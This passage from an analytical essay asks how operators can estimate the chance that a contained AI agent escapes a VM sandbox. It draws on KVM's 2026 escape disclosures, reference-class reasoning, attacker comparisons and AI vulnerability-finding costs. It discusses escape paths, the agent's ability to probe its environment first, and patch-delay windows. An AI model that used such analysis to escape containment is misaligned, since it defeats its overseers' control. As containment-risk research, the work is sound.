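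### What an analyst could have concluded about KVM in 2025

KVM is a good test of how far to trust a long record, because its record looked good at the end of 2025 and researchers then published several escapes from it in 2026. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), Hyunwoo Kim, who found three of those escapes, said that to the best of public knowledge nobody had previously shown a guest-to-host exploit that worked on both Intel and AMD hosts. Nobody had publicly demonstrated an escape from KVM on Arm chips either.

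For simplicity, this can be counted as 15 clean years, which favors KVM because it ignores any earlier exploits that worked on only one maker's chips. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of a clean 2026 was 15 ÷ 16, or 94%.

Kim published ITScape, an escape from KVM on Arm hosts, in June 2026. Januscape, the 16-year-old flaw that Kim had used in Google's kvmCTF programme, became public on July 6 (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). Kim released a demonstration that crashes the host, but withheld a version that he said takes full control of it. A month later he disclosed Zapscape and published a demonstration that can run commands on the host, although it wouldn't work in commercial clouds without changes (The Hacker News, 2026).

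KVM went 15 years without an escape, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2 escapes a year. At that rate, the chance of three or more escapes in one year is about 0.1%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for 2026. More likely, someone with the right skills started looking hard. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs credits Google's $250,000 bounty with motivating Kim.

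The next escape came from a challenge run by the cloud company Vercel (2026), which offered up to $1 million in total for escapes from its sandbox during the two weeks from August 18. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai succeeded, using a flaw now called PwnEscape. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, although Cybernews quoted Vercel's chief executive calling it a KVM zero-day. A tally of flaws in KVM itself would therefore leave out PwnEscape, even though it lets an attacker escape from a VM on a KVM host.

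Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that finding PwnEscape took three days and less than $700 in fees for an OpenAI model, though people also directed the search and checked the results. On Vercel's production machines, the researchers showed only that they could read some of the host's memory. They took full control in their own laboratory, where they ran Firecracker without the extra confinement that operators are supposed to use.

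In November, researchers disclosed another escape flaw in KVM, this one on AMD hosts. They had read 127 GB of memory from a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean from inside a guest, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026).

At least four of these flaws were already in Linux when the analyst was looking at KVM's record:

| Flaw | In the code since | Age at the end of 2025 | Became public |
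|---|---|---|---|
| PwnEscape | 2008 | 17 years | October 2026 |
| Januscape | 2010 | 15 years | July 2026 |
| Zapscape | 2020 | 5 years | August 2026 |
| The November flaw | 2022 | 3 years | November 2026 |

Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* gives the 2008 date, and Fikar's *Zapscape* gives the 2020 date. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* traces the November flaw to an incomplete fix in 2022.

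The analyst could have concluded that few people, if any, had published a working escape and that escapes were not a common form of crime. The analyst could also have reasonably predicted, from typical flaw lifetimes, that KVM contained undiscovered flaws. The record gave no good reason to think that a skilled person would fail to find one after months of looking.

Counting all 15 years as years of scrutiny would also have been a mistake. Januscape was in code that runs mainly when a host lets customers run further VMs inside their own. Krell says this optional code received minimal review for 16 years because most standard installations never use it. Zapscape and the November flaw also affect only hosts that offer the feature. An operator who had turned it off would have avoided all three, so the clean record may be due more to the more heavily used parts of KVM.

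Someone who counted only malicious attacks would see no change in KVM's record in 2026. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reports no known attacks using Januscape, and the reports on the other flaws don't describe any either.

### Does each repair make the boundary stronger?

Kernel developers have released fixes for all these flaws. A defender of KVM could therefore argue that an up-to-date host at the end of 2026 is safer than one was a year earlier, and that a burst of discoveries strengthens a boundary because it leads to fixes.

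OpenBSD's history supports this view. The number of newly reported flaws from the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period Ozment and Schechter studied to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data acceptably. It implied that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

That result contradicted earlier work by Rescorla, who could not rule out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter had better data on when each flaw entered the code, but they had no measure of how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill. Reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD's older code.

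Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both became more secure with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

Other evidence suggests that falling counts don't necessarily mean a system is getting stronger. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) tested whether fixes become rarer as flaws run out. For Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and for the web server Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. More workers may find more flaws, or more flaws may require more workers, so a count of fixes is hard to interpret on its own.

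Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws at the time of repair has been rising by about 43 days a year. They think it more likely that new flaws enter the code at least as fast as developers remove old ones than that developers are clearing an old backlog while adding few new flaws. If developers were clearing a backlog, young flaws should become scarce and the distribution of ages should change shape, but it stayed exponential as the average rose. More encouragingly, they found that flawed code gets replaced sooner than other code, and in Chromium the gap has been growing, which may mean that the project is maturing.

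How much a few repairs help depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose an attacker with a certain budget has a 10% chance of finding each flaw in a hypervisor. If there are five flaws, the chance of finding at least one is 41%, and fixing four of them lowers it to 10%. If there are 100 flaws, fixing four leaves the attacker almost certain to find another, even though the list of fixes would look the same in both cases.

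The gains from repairs also tend to shrink, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first in testing. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, extending the total testing time almost twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Some repairs introduce new flaws, as the incomplete one in 2022 apparently did. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that confidence in a fix comes from running the software for a long time without seeing it fail. By that standard, escape-free time from before a major repair should count for less afterward. The PwnEscape fix is also unfinished. According to Gerke, the developer responsible described it as an additional safeguard and planned a fuller check later.

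To settle the question, researchers would need to compare what people have found with how much effort they spent looking. Christey (2006) argued in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* that a product's history of bugs doesn't indicate its current security, and that it would be better to ask who has audited the product, how thoroughly, and how complex the flaws they found are.

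AI systems make such a measurement more practical because a laboratory can repeat a search with the same model and budget. If a search like the one behind PwnEscape costs $700 in model fees now, and finding a comparable flaw with the same model costs $7,000 in two years, the repairs have probably made the boundary stronger, but if the cost hasn't changed, they probably haven't. The laboratory would have to keep using the old model, since a better one could make the search cheaper even if the software had improved.

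The ages of newly found flaws would also help. If nearly all of them dated from before 2020, that would suggest that developers are clearing a backlog, whereas many recent ones would suggest that new flaws are replacing the ones they fix. The flaws in the table date from 2008, 2010, 2020 and 2022, too few to tell which is happening.

Researchers could also check how good a search is by running it on old versions of KVM that contain flaws like Januscape. If the search found nine in ten of the old flaws and none in the current code, that would be much better evidence that the current code is strong than 15 years without a known escape. The test would have to use a model trained before those flaws became public, because a later model might reproduce them from its training data.

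## Which group of past attackers should an AI agent be compared with?

Independent researchers broke out of KVM several times in 2026. Reports on those escapes describe no criminal attacks, and nobody attacked KVM on stage in Berlin. An operator's estimate of how well KVM will contain an AI agent therefore depends on the comparison group, so the operator has to decide which group the agent resembles.

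### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century using an imaginary man, John Smith, who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose 98% of men aged 30 live another year, but only 90% of residents of India and 20% of men with cancer do. Smith belongs to all three groups, and the statistics alone don't show which group's survival rate to use for him.

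If one group lies inside another, the narrower one is usually the better guide, but it is harder to choose between groups that only partly overlap. Venn imagined that moving to Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures apply to an Englishman with consumption. But if such people are a small part of each group, both figures could be correct even if Madeira killed all of them or cured all of them. Venn thought that in practice we would go by the state of the man's lungs, because it affects his health more than his birthplace does. That judgement relies on medical knowledge, which neither frequency provides.

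An AI agent fits into more than one group of past attackers. It starts inside the boundary, as a hired security tester might, and it can run in thousands of copies, as an automated testing tool can. Hardly any past attackers have done both, so there is little historical data on the combination.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised in the 1930s that we should use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. For a 40-year-old man with tuberculosis, that means 40-year-old men with tuberculosis, or a narrower class once a doctor has taken an X-ray. Over many predictions, following this advice makes us right more often. If an event happens in half of all cases, someone who always predicts it is right half the time. If the class splits into two equal parts, where the event happens 25% and 75% of the time, someone who predicts the more likely outcome in each part is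 right 75% of the time. We can ignore divisions that don't change the frequency, such as the first letter of the patient's name.

*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that one can often reach a reasonable and informative conclusion even when two reference classes conflict and nobody has good figures for their overlap. It notes that many philosophers follow Reichenbach in thinking that no inference is possible in such cases.

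Giving up on frequencies doesn't remove the problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every major account of probability. For example, someone who thinks of probabilities as personal degrees of belief can avoid choosing a class by requiring only that the beliefs be consistent with one another. But then a 1% and a 90% chance of escape are equally acceptable, which doesn't help the operator. If beliefs must also fit the evidence, the operator has to decide which evidence is relevant, and that raises the same problem as choosing a class.

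According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A company that runs millions of agent tasks and checks the results could learn which kinds of task lead to trouble, but predicting whether a new model can break a particular hypervisor is closer to an individual case.

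### Similarity and sample size

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled. He included the reliability condition because a narrow class may contain too few cases. Venn recommended widening the class as long as the extra cases make up for the loss of similarity.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of escaping with a given budget. The operator doesn't know this, but has results from 400 attempts by attackers of all kinds, whose true success rate is 5%. An estimate from those attempts will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. An estimate from only ten attempts by attackers just like the agent will typically be off by about 13 points. With five such attempts, the typical error rises to 18 points. The smaller group therefore gives a better estimate than the larger one only if it includes at least eight attempts.

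If the agent's true chance is 8%, the large class is a much closer match, and the operator would need 73 cases from the narrow class to do better.

The operator can calculate the sampling error from the data but not the error from using the wrong reference class. Another 4,000 attempts by attackers of all kinds would give a very precise estimate of 5%, which would still be 15 points too low for the first agent.

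### The candidates

Arguments about containment draw on several groups of attackers, including red teams and fuzzers. A red team is a group of testers that a company hires to attack its own systems. The red teams relevant here start with access to the inside of the sandbox. A fuzzer is a program that feeds a target huge numbers of random or altered inputs and records the ones that make the target misbehave.

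| Group | Starting point | Knowledge of the target | Motive to escape | Effort and cost per attempt | Parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, for comparison | Inside | Broad; can inspect the guest | Depends on task and training | The operator sets the budget; often cheap | As many as the operator pays for |
| All attackers on all sandboxes | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
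| Profit-seeking criminals | Usually outside | Usually shallow | Money | Low, unless the return is high | Many victims, few methods |
| State exploit teams | Usually outside | Deep | Secrets | Months of expert work | Few |
| Contest and bounty specialists | Inside | Deep | Prizes and reputation | Often weeks or months | Few, but more with AI tools |
| Red teams | Inside | Often includes the client's documents | A contract | A fixed number of days | Few |
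| Fuzzers | Usually a test copy | Only what their developers build in | None | A tiny fraction of a cent per input | Thousands |
| Earlier AI models | Inside | Similar, but usually weaker | Instructions, in directed tests | Often about a dollar in container tests | Many |

The groups also differ in how much anyone can learn about them:

| Group | Number of cases | Completeness of reporting |
|---|---|---|
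| All attackers on all sandboxes | The most | Uneven, with few failures |
| Profit-seeking criminals | Few known escapes | Poor |
| State exploit teams | Very few | Probably the worst |
| Contest and bounty specialists | A few escapes a year | Good for attempts on stage, poor for abandoned searches |
| Red teams | Unknown, perhaps many | Good in clients' files, poor in public |
| Fuzzers | Billions of inputs, few escapes | Good where developers publish their logs |
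| Earlier AI models | Many runs of a few models | Good for published tests, unknown for private ones |

The class of all attackers on all sandboxes has the most data, but its success rate is an average over whoever happened to attack.

Criminals are the right comparison for someone who worries about criminals using AI agents. Their record is a poor guide to an agent's chance of success, because they avoid work and usually have easier ways to make money. State teams are a better match for an agent with a large budget and one particular target, but their failures and most of their successes are secret. The best data on such a group, BUSBY's 207 exploits, is available because the group chose to share it. It covers finished exploits and leaves out failed searches.

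Specialists who compete in hacking contests or hunt for bug bounties attack current products from inside a guest. Their successes are well documented, but the record mostly leaves out searches that ended without an exploit.

Red teams correct that fault because the client pays them whether or not they get out, so their reports include failures. They are the nearest human equivalent of a directed test. However, a client may allow two weeks and forbid anything that could crash its machines, which gives testers good reason to look for misconfigurations and known flaws rather than spend all their time looking for a zero-day. Many of their successes will therefore be bypasses. Also, few of their reports become public.

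Like AI agents, fuzzers are fast, cheap to run and easy to run in parallel. They also record exactly how many attempts they make. But they find crashes, and someone still has to work out whether a crash could lead to an escape. A fuzzer's failed inputs are also weak evidence about what an attacker who reads the code could do.

Earlier AI models match a new agent on almost every characteristic compared. Their main weakness as a comparison group is that newer models tend to be more capable, so the earlier models' success rate is out of date by the time anyone wants to use it. The sample is also smaller than it looks. If researchers run five models 1,000 times each, they learn a lot about those five, but for predicting a sixth, the sample is closer to five cases than 5,000.

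The relevant features depend on what the operator wants to estimate. Motive mainly affects how often an attacker tries, while foothold, skill and effort affect whether a try succeeds. An estimate that combines one group's attempt rate with another group's success rate can still be badly wrong, because attackers often decide whether to try based on whether they think they would succeed.

### Does a new kind of attacker have a reference class?

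Some people think no class in the table is good enough. Their argument is part of a longer dispute about the "outside view", which originally meant predicting a case from how similar cases turned out instead of from its own details. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has argued that this works well when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as when students use the time their earlier essays took to predict how long the next one will take. If the new case is unlike anything before it, each side in an argument can choose a class that favours its own conclusion.

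Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the term "outside view" has spread to cover so many kinds of reasoning that it does more harm than good. He had once urged people to use the outside view far more, after reviewing research on skilled forecasters. He suggests naming the specific kind of reasoning instead, such as reference class forecasting, analogy, trend extrapolation or deference to experts. Some readers replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a useful term, and that it would be better to warn people against giving outside views too much weight.

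Kokotajlo's advice is useful here whatever one thinks of the term. Without a count of attempts, "VM escapes are extremely rare" is closer to an analogy between agents and past customers than to reference class forecasting. "People have broken everything else" is also an analogy. "Each model does better than the last in escape tests" is trend extrapolation. An operator would check the analogies by asking how closely agents resemble the people they are compared with, and the extrapolation by asking whether the trend will continue.

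The evidence for using base rates is quite good in areas where events repeat. Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts over about two decades and found that simple extrapolation from the past beat most of them. But a good average score can hide the failures that matter most. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Naive models came close to both targets by using past values of the outcome and a few facts such as population size. A model that only projects the past forward necessarily misses every new conflict and every end to an old one.

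Suppose a boundary has no publicly known escapes for 15 years and then several in the 16th. Someone who predicted each year that there would be none would have been right 94% of the time, but wrong in the year when an operator most needed a warning.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out every comparison, because an agent can be new in some ways and ordinary in others. An agent that exploits a flaw in KVM is using the same flaw a human would. But the agent also starts inside the boundary, runs as many copies and can make each attempt with little effort, a combination with few precedents among humans.

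An operator can average the estimates from several classes to avoid relying on one. Suppose the record of criminals suggests a 0.1% chance of escape, that of red teams 5% and that of contestants 50%. The ordinary average is 18%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three and takes the cube root, is 2.9%. The operator would need a reason to prefer one of these, and the three records don't provide one. The result also depends on how finely the classes are divided. If the operator splits criminals into three kinds, each at 0.1%, the ordinary average falls to 11% without any new evidence.

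Averaging works best when the errors partly cancel. The records here share some gaps, such as abandoned searches, so their errors may not. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) had three statistical models that fitted their data about equally well. They reported each model's result separately, partly because averaging can make an estimate look more precise than it is. An operator could likewise report "0.1% if the agent behaves like a criminal, 50% if it behaves like a contestant", which would at least show that the estimates differ because of what they assume about the agent's behavior.

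### When the adversary adapts

Terrorism analysts had a similar argument in the years after September 11, 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security had adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. One version of it defines risk as

**probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences**

The first two factors correspond to the attempt rate and success rate for escapes. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the method can mislead because terrorists, unlike reactors, learn and change their plans.

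In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. Terrorists who see the ranking avoid the top two, which defenders will be ready for, and the bottom two, which will probably fail, and choose the middle one. The attacks that the experts thought most likely therefore never happen. If the terrorists instead attempt whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true even if the experts produced it with a random number generator.

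Venn noticed a milder version of this. If an insurer charged consumptives going to Madeira less than other Englishmen going there, consumptive Englishmen would apply as consumptives rather than as Englishmen, and both of the insurer's tables would become inaccurate.

Attackers can also distort the figures without seeing any forecast, by choosing when to attack. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose the chance each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An impatient attacker who strikes every day makes 365 attempts a year, and half succeed, for about 183 successes. A patient attacker who waits for a chance of at least 90% makes about 37 attempts, of which 95% succeed, for about 35 successes. An analyst who combined the impatient attacker's attempts with the patient attacker's success rate would predict 347 successes,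 far too many for either of them. It is easy to make the same mistake with an AI agent, by combining its many low-effort attempts with the success rate of contestants who came with a finished exploit.

#### What the attacker can find out

In another example, an attacker can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either attack kills a million people if it succeeds undefended. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker will choose whichever attack looks more likely to work. Conventional analysis recommends defending B because its published chance of success is higher.

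But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. The numbers in Brown and Cox give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can check first | Defend A | Defend B | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending B is best only if the attacker can't check anything. Brown and Cox recommend picking the option whose worst result is least bad, which they call a robust choice. Here that means defending both lightly, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, while defending B could lead to 342,000.

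They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both attacks, because the attacker then gives up if neither will work. This seems wrong on their own numbers. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

A contained AI agent can often inspect its surroundings before it attempts an exploit, so its success rate per attempt could be much higher than that of attackers who have to guess, even against the same boundary.

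#### Pooled records

The most relevant example for choosing a reference class uses an invented record of past attacks:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both elite and ordinary attackers. But elite attackers nearly always chose A, so a defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that A is about four times as dangerous as B. If stronger defences against A push everyone towards B, the success rate will roughly double within each group.

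Now suppose A and B are two sandboxes. An operator who relies on the bottom row will put an agent in B, where only 11% of attempts have succeeded. But if the agent resembles the elite attackers, B is the worse choice, because their success rate was 91% on B and 50% on A. The 91% comes from only 11 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%, but even the low end is above 50%. Those 11 attempts are therefore a better guide to how such an agent would do in B than the 1,011 attempts by all attackers.

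Records of real escapes rarely include the attacker's skill, so an operator usually has only the bottom row. The table shows that this row can reverse the true order, but not how often it does in practice.

### The case for still using numbers

Ezell, lead author of a paper Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of information they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell also has a point, since a counterexample doesn't show that the alternative will do better.

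Other critics of the standard method kept the probabilities but estimated them differently. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Gregory Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions like natural hazards can change the ranking of risks and may lead analysts to underestimate them. He recommends modelling what the adversary wants. Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared several techniques for screening cargo for radioactive material in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*. They found that directly estimating what attackers will do requires a complex judgement, especially when attackers respond to the defences. Methods that model the attacker's decision break this judgement into smaller parts and show how each defence shifts the risk elsewhere. Rios and Rios Insua explore a framework of this kind in *Adversarial Risk Analysis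 for Counterterrorism Modeling*, for decisions that involve both intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes.

For an AI agent, such a model might start with the task, the open paths out of the sandbox and the agent's budget. It could predict, for example, that closing a path will reduce bypasses but increase attempts on the boundary. A base rate from a period when the path was open would not reflect this change.

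The robust approach also needs numbers. If an operator allows any chance of escape from 0 to 100%, the worst case is always a certain escape, and the approach will usually lead to the most restrictive option or to not running the agent at all. To get a more useful answer, the operator has to rule out some of those probabilities, and past cases are one of the few grounds for doing so.

Evidence also suggests that frequencies can be informative about large numbers of adversaries. Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the September 11 attacks from the data, then used the remaining record to estimate the probability of at least one attack of that size. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the model, so they concluded that such an attack wasn't a statistical outlier.

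The calculation is possible because the number of deaths per attack follows a regular pattern. Starting from attacks that kill at least ten people, each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll makes attacks about 25 times rarer. By this pattern, an attack that kills at least ten people has roughly a one in 3,000 chance of killing 3,000 or more. The pattern held for 40 years, even as terrorist groups formed and disappeared and suicide attacks became more common.

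This is a reasonable reply to the view that adaptation makes all statistics about attackers useless. But the method treats the attacks as if a single worldwide process produced them. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and follow the same distribution, and how best to model such rare events.

The estimate covers the whole world over four decades, so even if it is sound, it doesn't show which city terrorists will attack or whether a particular defence will stop them. The equivalent for isolation would be a forecast of how many VM escapes will become public next year. That might help an insurer or a regulator, but would not give an operator the probability that a particular agent will escape from a particular host.

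## What carries over from human attackers to a new kind of attacker?

Every escape in the record involved a particular boundary and a particular attacker. Nguyen Hoang Thach's escape from ESXi in Berlin depended on ESXi's flaw and default configuration, and on the skill, preparation and interest in a $200,000 prize that he and his team brought to it. An AI agent in a VM on the same version of ESXi would have the same flaw to exploit, but not Nguyen's experience or his reasons for trying.

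| Feature | Belongs to | What carries over to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the code | Boundary | All of them, for the same version |
| Configuration | Boundary | All of it, if the operator uses the same settings |
| Patch delay | Boundary | The length of the delay, but not what an attacker can do in that time |
| Skill | Attacker | Nothing without a separate test |
| Time and money | Attacker | Nothing, because the agent's operator sets the budget |
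| Motive | Attacker | Nothing, because it depends on the agent's task and training |
| Willingness to be caught | Attacker | Nothing, because an agent doesn't face prison |

Patch delay is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine. A two-week delay is fairly safe if attackers need a month to work out an exploit from the fix. The research group Epoch AI had an openly available model, GLM 5.3, attack six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. According to Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox*, the model broke all six, taking 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack, and some trials cost about $1,000. An attacker that fast could develop an exploit well before a two-week delay ended.

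Some delays are also hard for an operator to notice. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to a released version, so a machine with every available update can still have a known flaw. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find.

How hard a flaw is to find depends on the attacker as well as the boundary, so calling a hypervisor hard to break is a claim about both the hypervisor and the people who have attacked it so far.

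### When a finding can move to a new population

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers can apply an experiment's results to a different population, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average.

Suppose the treatment cures 60% of people under 50 in Los Angeles and 30% of older people. If 70% of the city's residents are under 50, it cures 51% overall (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%). If only 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, it should cure 42% there. This calculation applies Los Angeles cure rates to New York ages, so it is valid only if the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age.

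Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. They assume that unmarked mechanisms are the same in both, and only those mechanisms can justify applying findings from one population to the other. If every mechanism might differ, nothing learned in one population applies to the other.

Human and AI attackers attack the same software, so its flaws and settings carry over, but the chance of finding each flaw has to be measured again for AI attackers.

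Another of their examples shows how a plausible adjustment can go wrong. Suppose the researchers don't know people's ages and adjust for language skills instead. If New Yorkers simply learn language skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skills will typically differ in age, and so may respond differently to the treatment.

Exam scores could mislead an operator in the same way. Suppose people who score 90% on a security exam can escape from a certain sandbox half the time. They usually got that score through years of practice, which also helps them escape. A model might score 90% because it read similar questions in training, so the same score wouldn't imply that it also has a 50% chance of escape.

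Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to list what might go wrong when applying a result elsewhere but seldom state what would make it valid. Applying an escape rate elsewhere would require the same version and settings, the same starting position, and a known chance that the agent finds each kind of flaw. An operator can check the first two but has to test the agent to learn the third.

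### Why successes carry over better than failures

A human escape shows that at least one series of actions leads out of that version of the boundary in that configuration. Until the operator installs a fix, any other attacker who can carry out those actions can escape too.

A failed human attack shows only that certain people, with a certain amount of effort, didn't find a way out. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that we can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever guess it.

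Pessimists can misuse this asymmetry. Herley notes that a claim that something bad will happen can't be refuted either, unless it has a deadline. No number of failed attacks can refute "Someone will eventually break this VM," but an operator can test "This model will escape from this VM within a month on a budget of $10,000."

Failed human attacks are still some evidence that a system will contain an AI. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hypervisor contains one usable flaw. A team with an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists searches and finds nothing. The probability that the flaw exists falls to 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6). An agent with a 90% chance of finding the flaw if it exists now has a 15% chance of escaping, down from 45% before the search.

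The team's failure to find a flaw is less reassuring if the agent can find flaws the team would miss. Suppose the flaw, if it exists, is equally likely to be of a familiar kind, which the team finds 80% of the time, or an unfamiliar kind, which it never finds. After the failed search, there is a 6% chance of a familiar flaw and a 31% chance of an unfamiliar one. If the agent would find either kind 90% of the time, its chance of escaping is 34%.

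### Is an AI agent at least as capable?

The argument that AI will break whatever people have broken depends on the often unstated premise that the AI is at least as capable as those people in every respect that mattered to their success. An AI that is better than people on average could still fail at one necessary step.

This premise doesn't always hold even between successive AI models. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, though most comparisons still favour the newer model.

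Human attackers have some advantages that skill at reading code would not replace. They can plug a device into a server, take a job at a cloud provider or make friends with someone who works there. Contestants at Pwn2Own also rehearse on their own copies of the target. An agent without internet access may be able to practise only on the machine it is running on, where a failed attempt could crash the system or alert its operator.

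Patience may be less of an advantage for human attackers than it seems. AISI measured the fewest tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) used in a successful run on each task. Tasks that would take a skilled person an hour took millions of tokens, and those that would take a week took billions. This number grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0.

If a week's work takes 2 billion tokens, a 50-week project would take between about 31 billion and 100 billion. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the most expensive runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost just under $60 each. At that price, the project would cost roughly $37,000 to $120,000, about as much as an engineer's salary. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tasks AISI tested and ignores the cost of failed runs, but it suggests that an operator could buy the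 equivalent of a year of persistent human work.

The premise looks fairly strong for finding flaws in code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the company's engineers found no kind of flaw that people can discover but Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can't. They also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, is more reserved. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) calls AI "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context, so many reports describe real bugs that don't threaten security. An agent with this weakness would waste time on useless flaws, but it could test its ideas and move on.

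AI agents are also fast and cheap. *Revelio* (2026) describes a system that found 19 previously unknown flaws for about $300 in total. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each.

Ten copies of one AI model are likely to find many of the same flaws, so together they may find little more than one would. Researchers who use the same AI tools already overlap in this way. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May 2026 that their duplicate reports had made the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

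### How success grows with effort

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured the effect of more computing power on random testing. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of extra machines, they divided the recorded times by the number of machines, which assumes the machines share all findings instantly.

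By this estimate, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the flaws that one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the number of machines uncovered only about as many new flaws as the previous doubling.

Doubling the number of random inputs roughly doubles the chance of triggering any one rare flaw. But a program has many flaws, some far rarer than others. If each flaw is half as likely to be triggered as the one before, doubling the inputs exposes only about one more. At that rate, if finding 10 flaws costs $1,000, finding 11 costs $2,000, and finding 20 costs about $1 million.

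Whoever searches first has an advantage on this curve. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and fixes the five new flaws this reveals. An attacker with 5 million machines and the same fuzzer would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw in a month.

An attacker who reads the code can notice a mistake in a part that random inputs almost never reach, whereas a random fuzzer's chance of triggering a flaw depends on how many inputs reach it. Finding one mistake can also suggest where to look for similar ones. Böhme and Falk limit their result to random fuzzers and to flaws whose chances of discovery are very unequal. One expert they quote says that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the fuzzing needed by orders of magnitude.

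*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a mathematical model to compare four methods of searching for flaws. The simplest fuzzer stops finding flaws after a few months, while the other three methods still find new ones after ten years. More computing power is therefore worth buying only while the method is "creative" enough to keep finding flaws.

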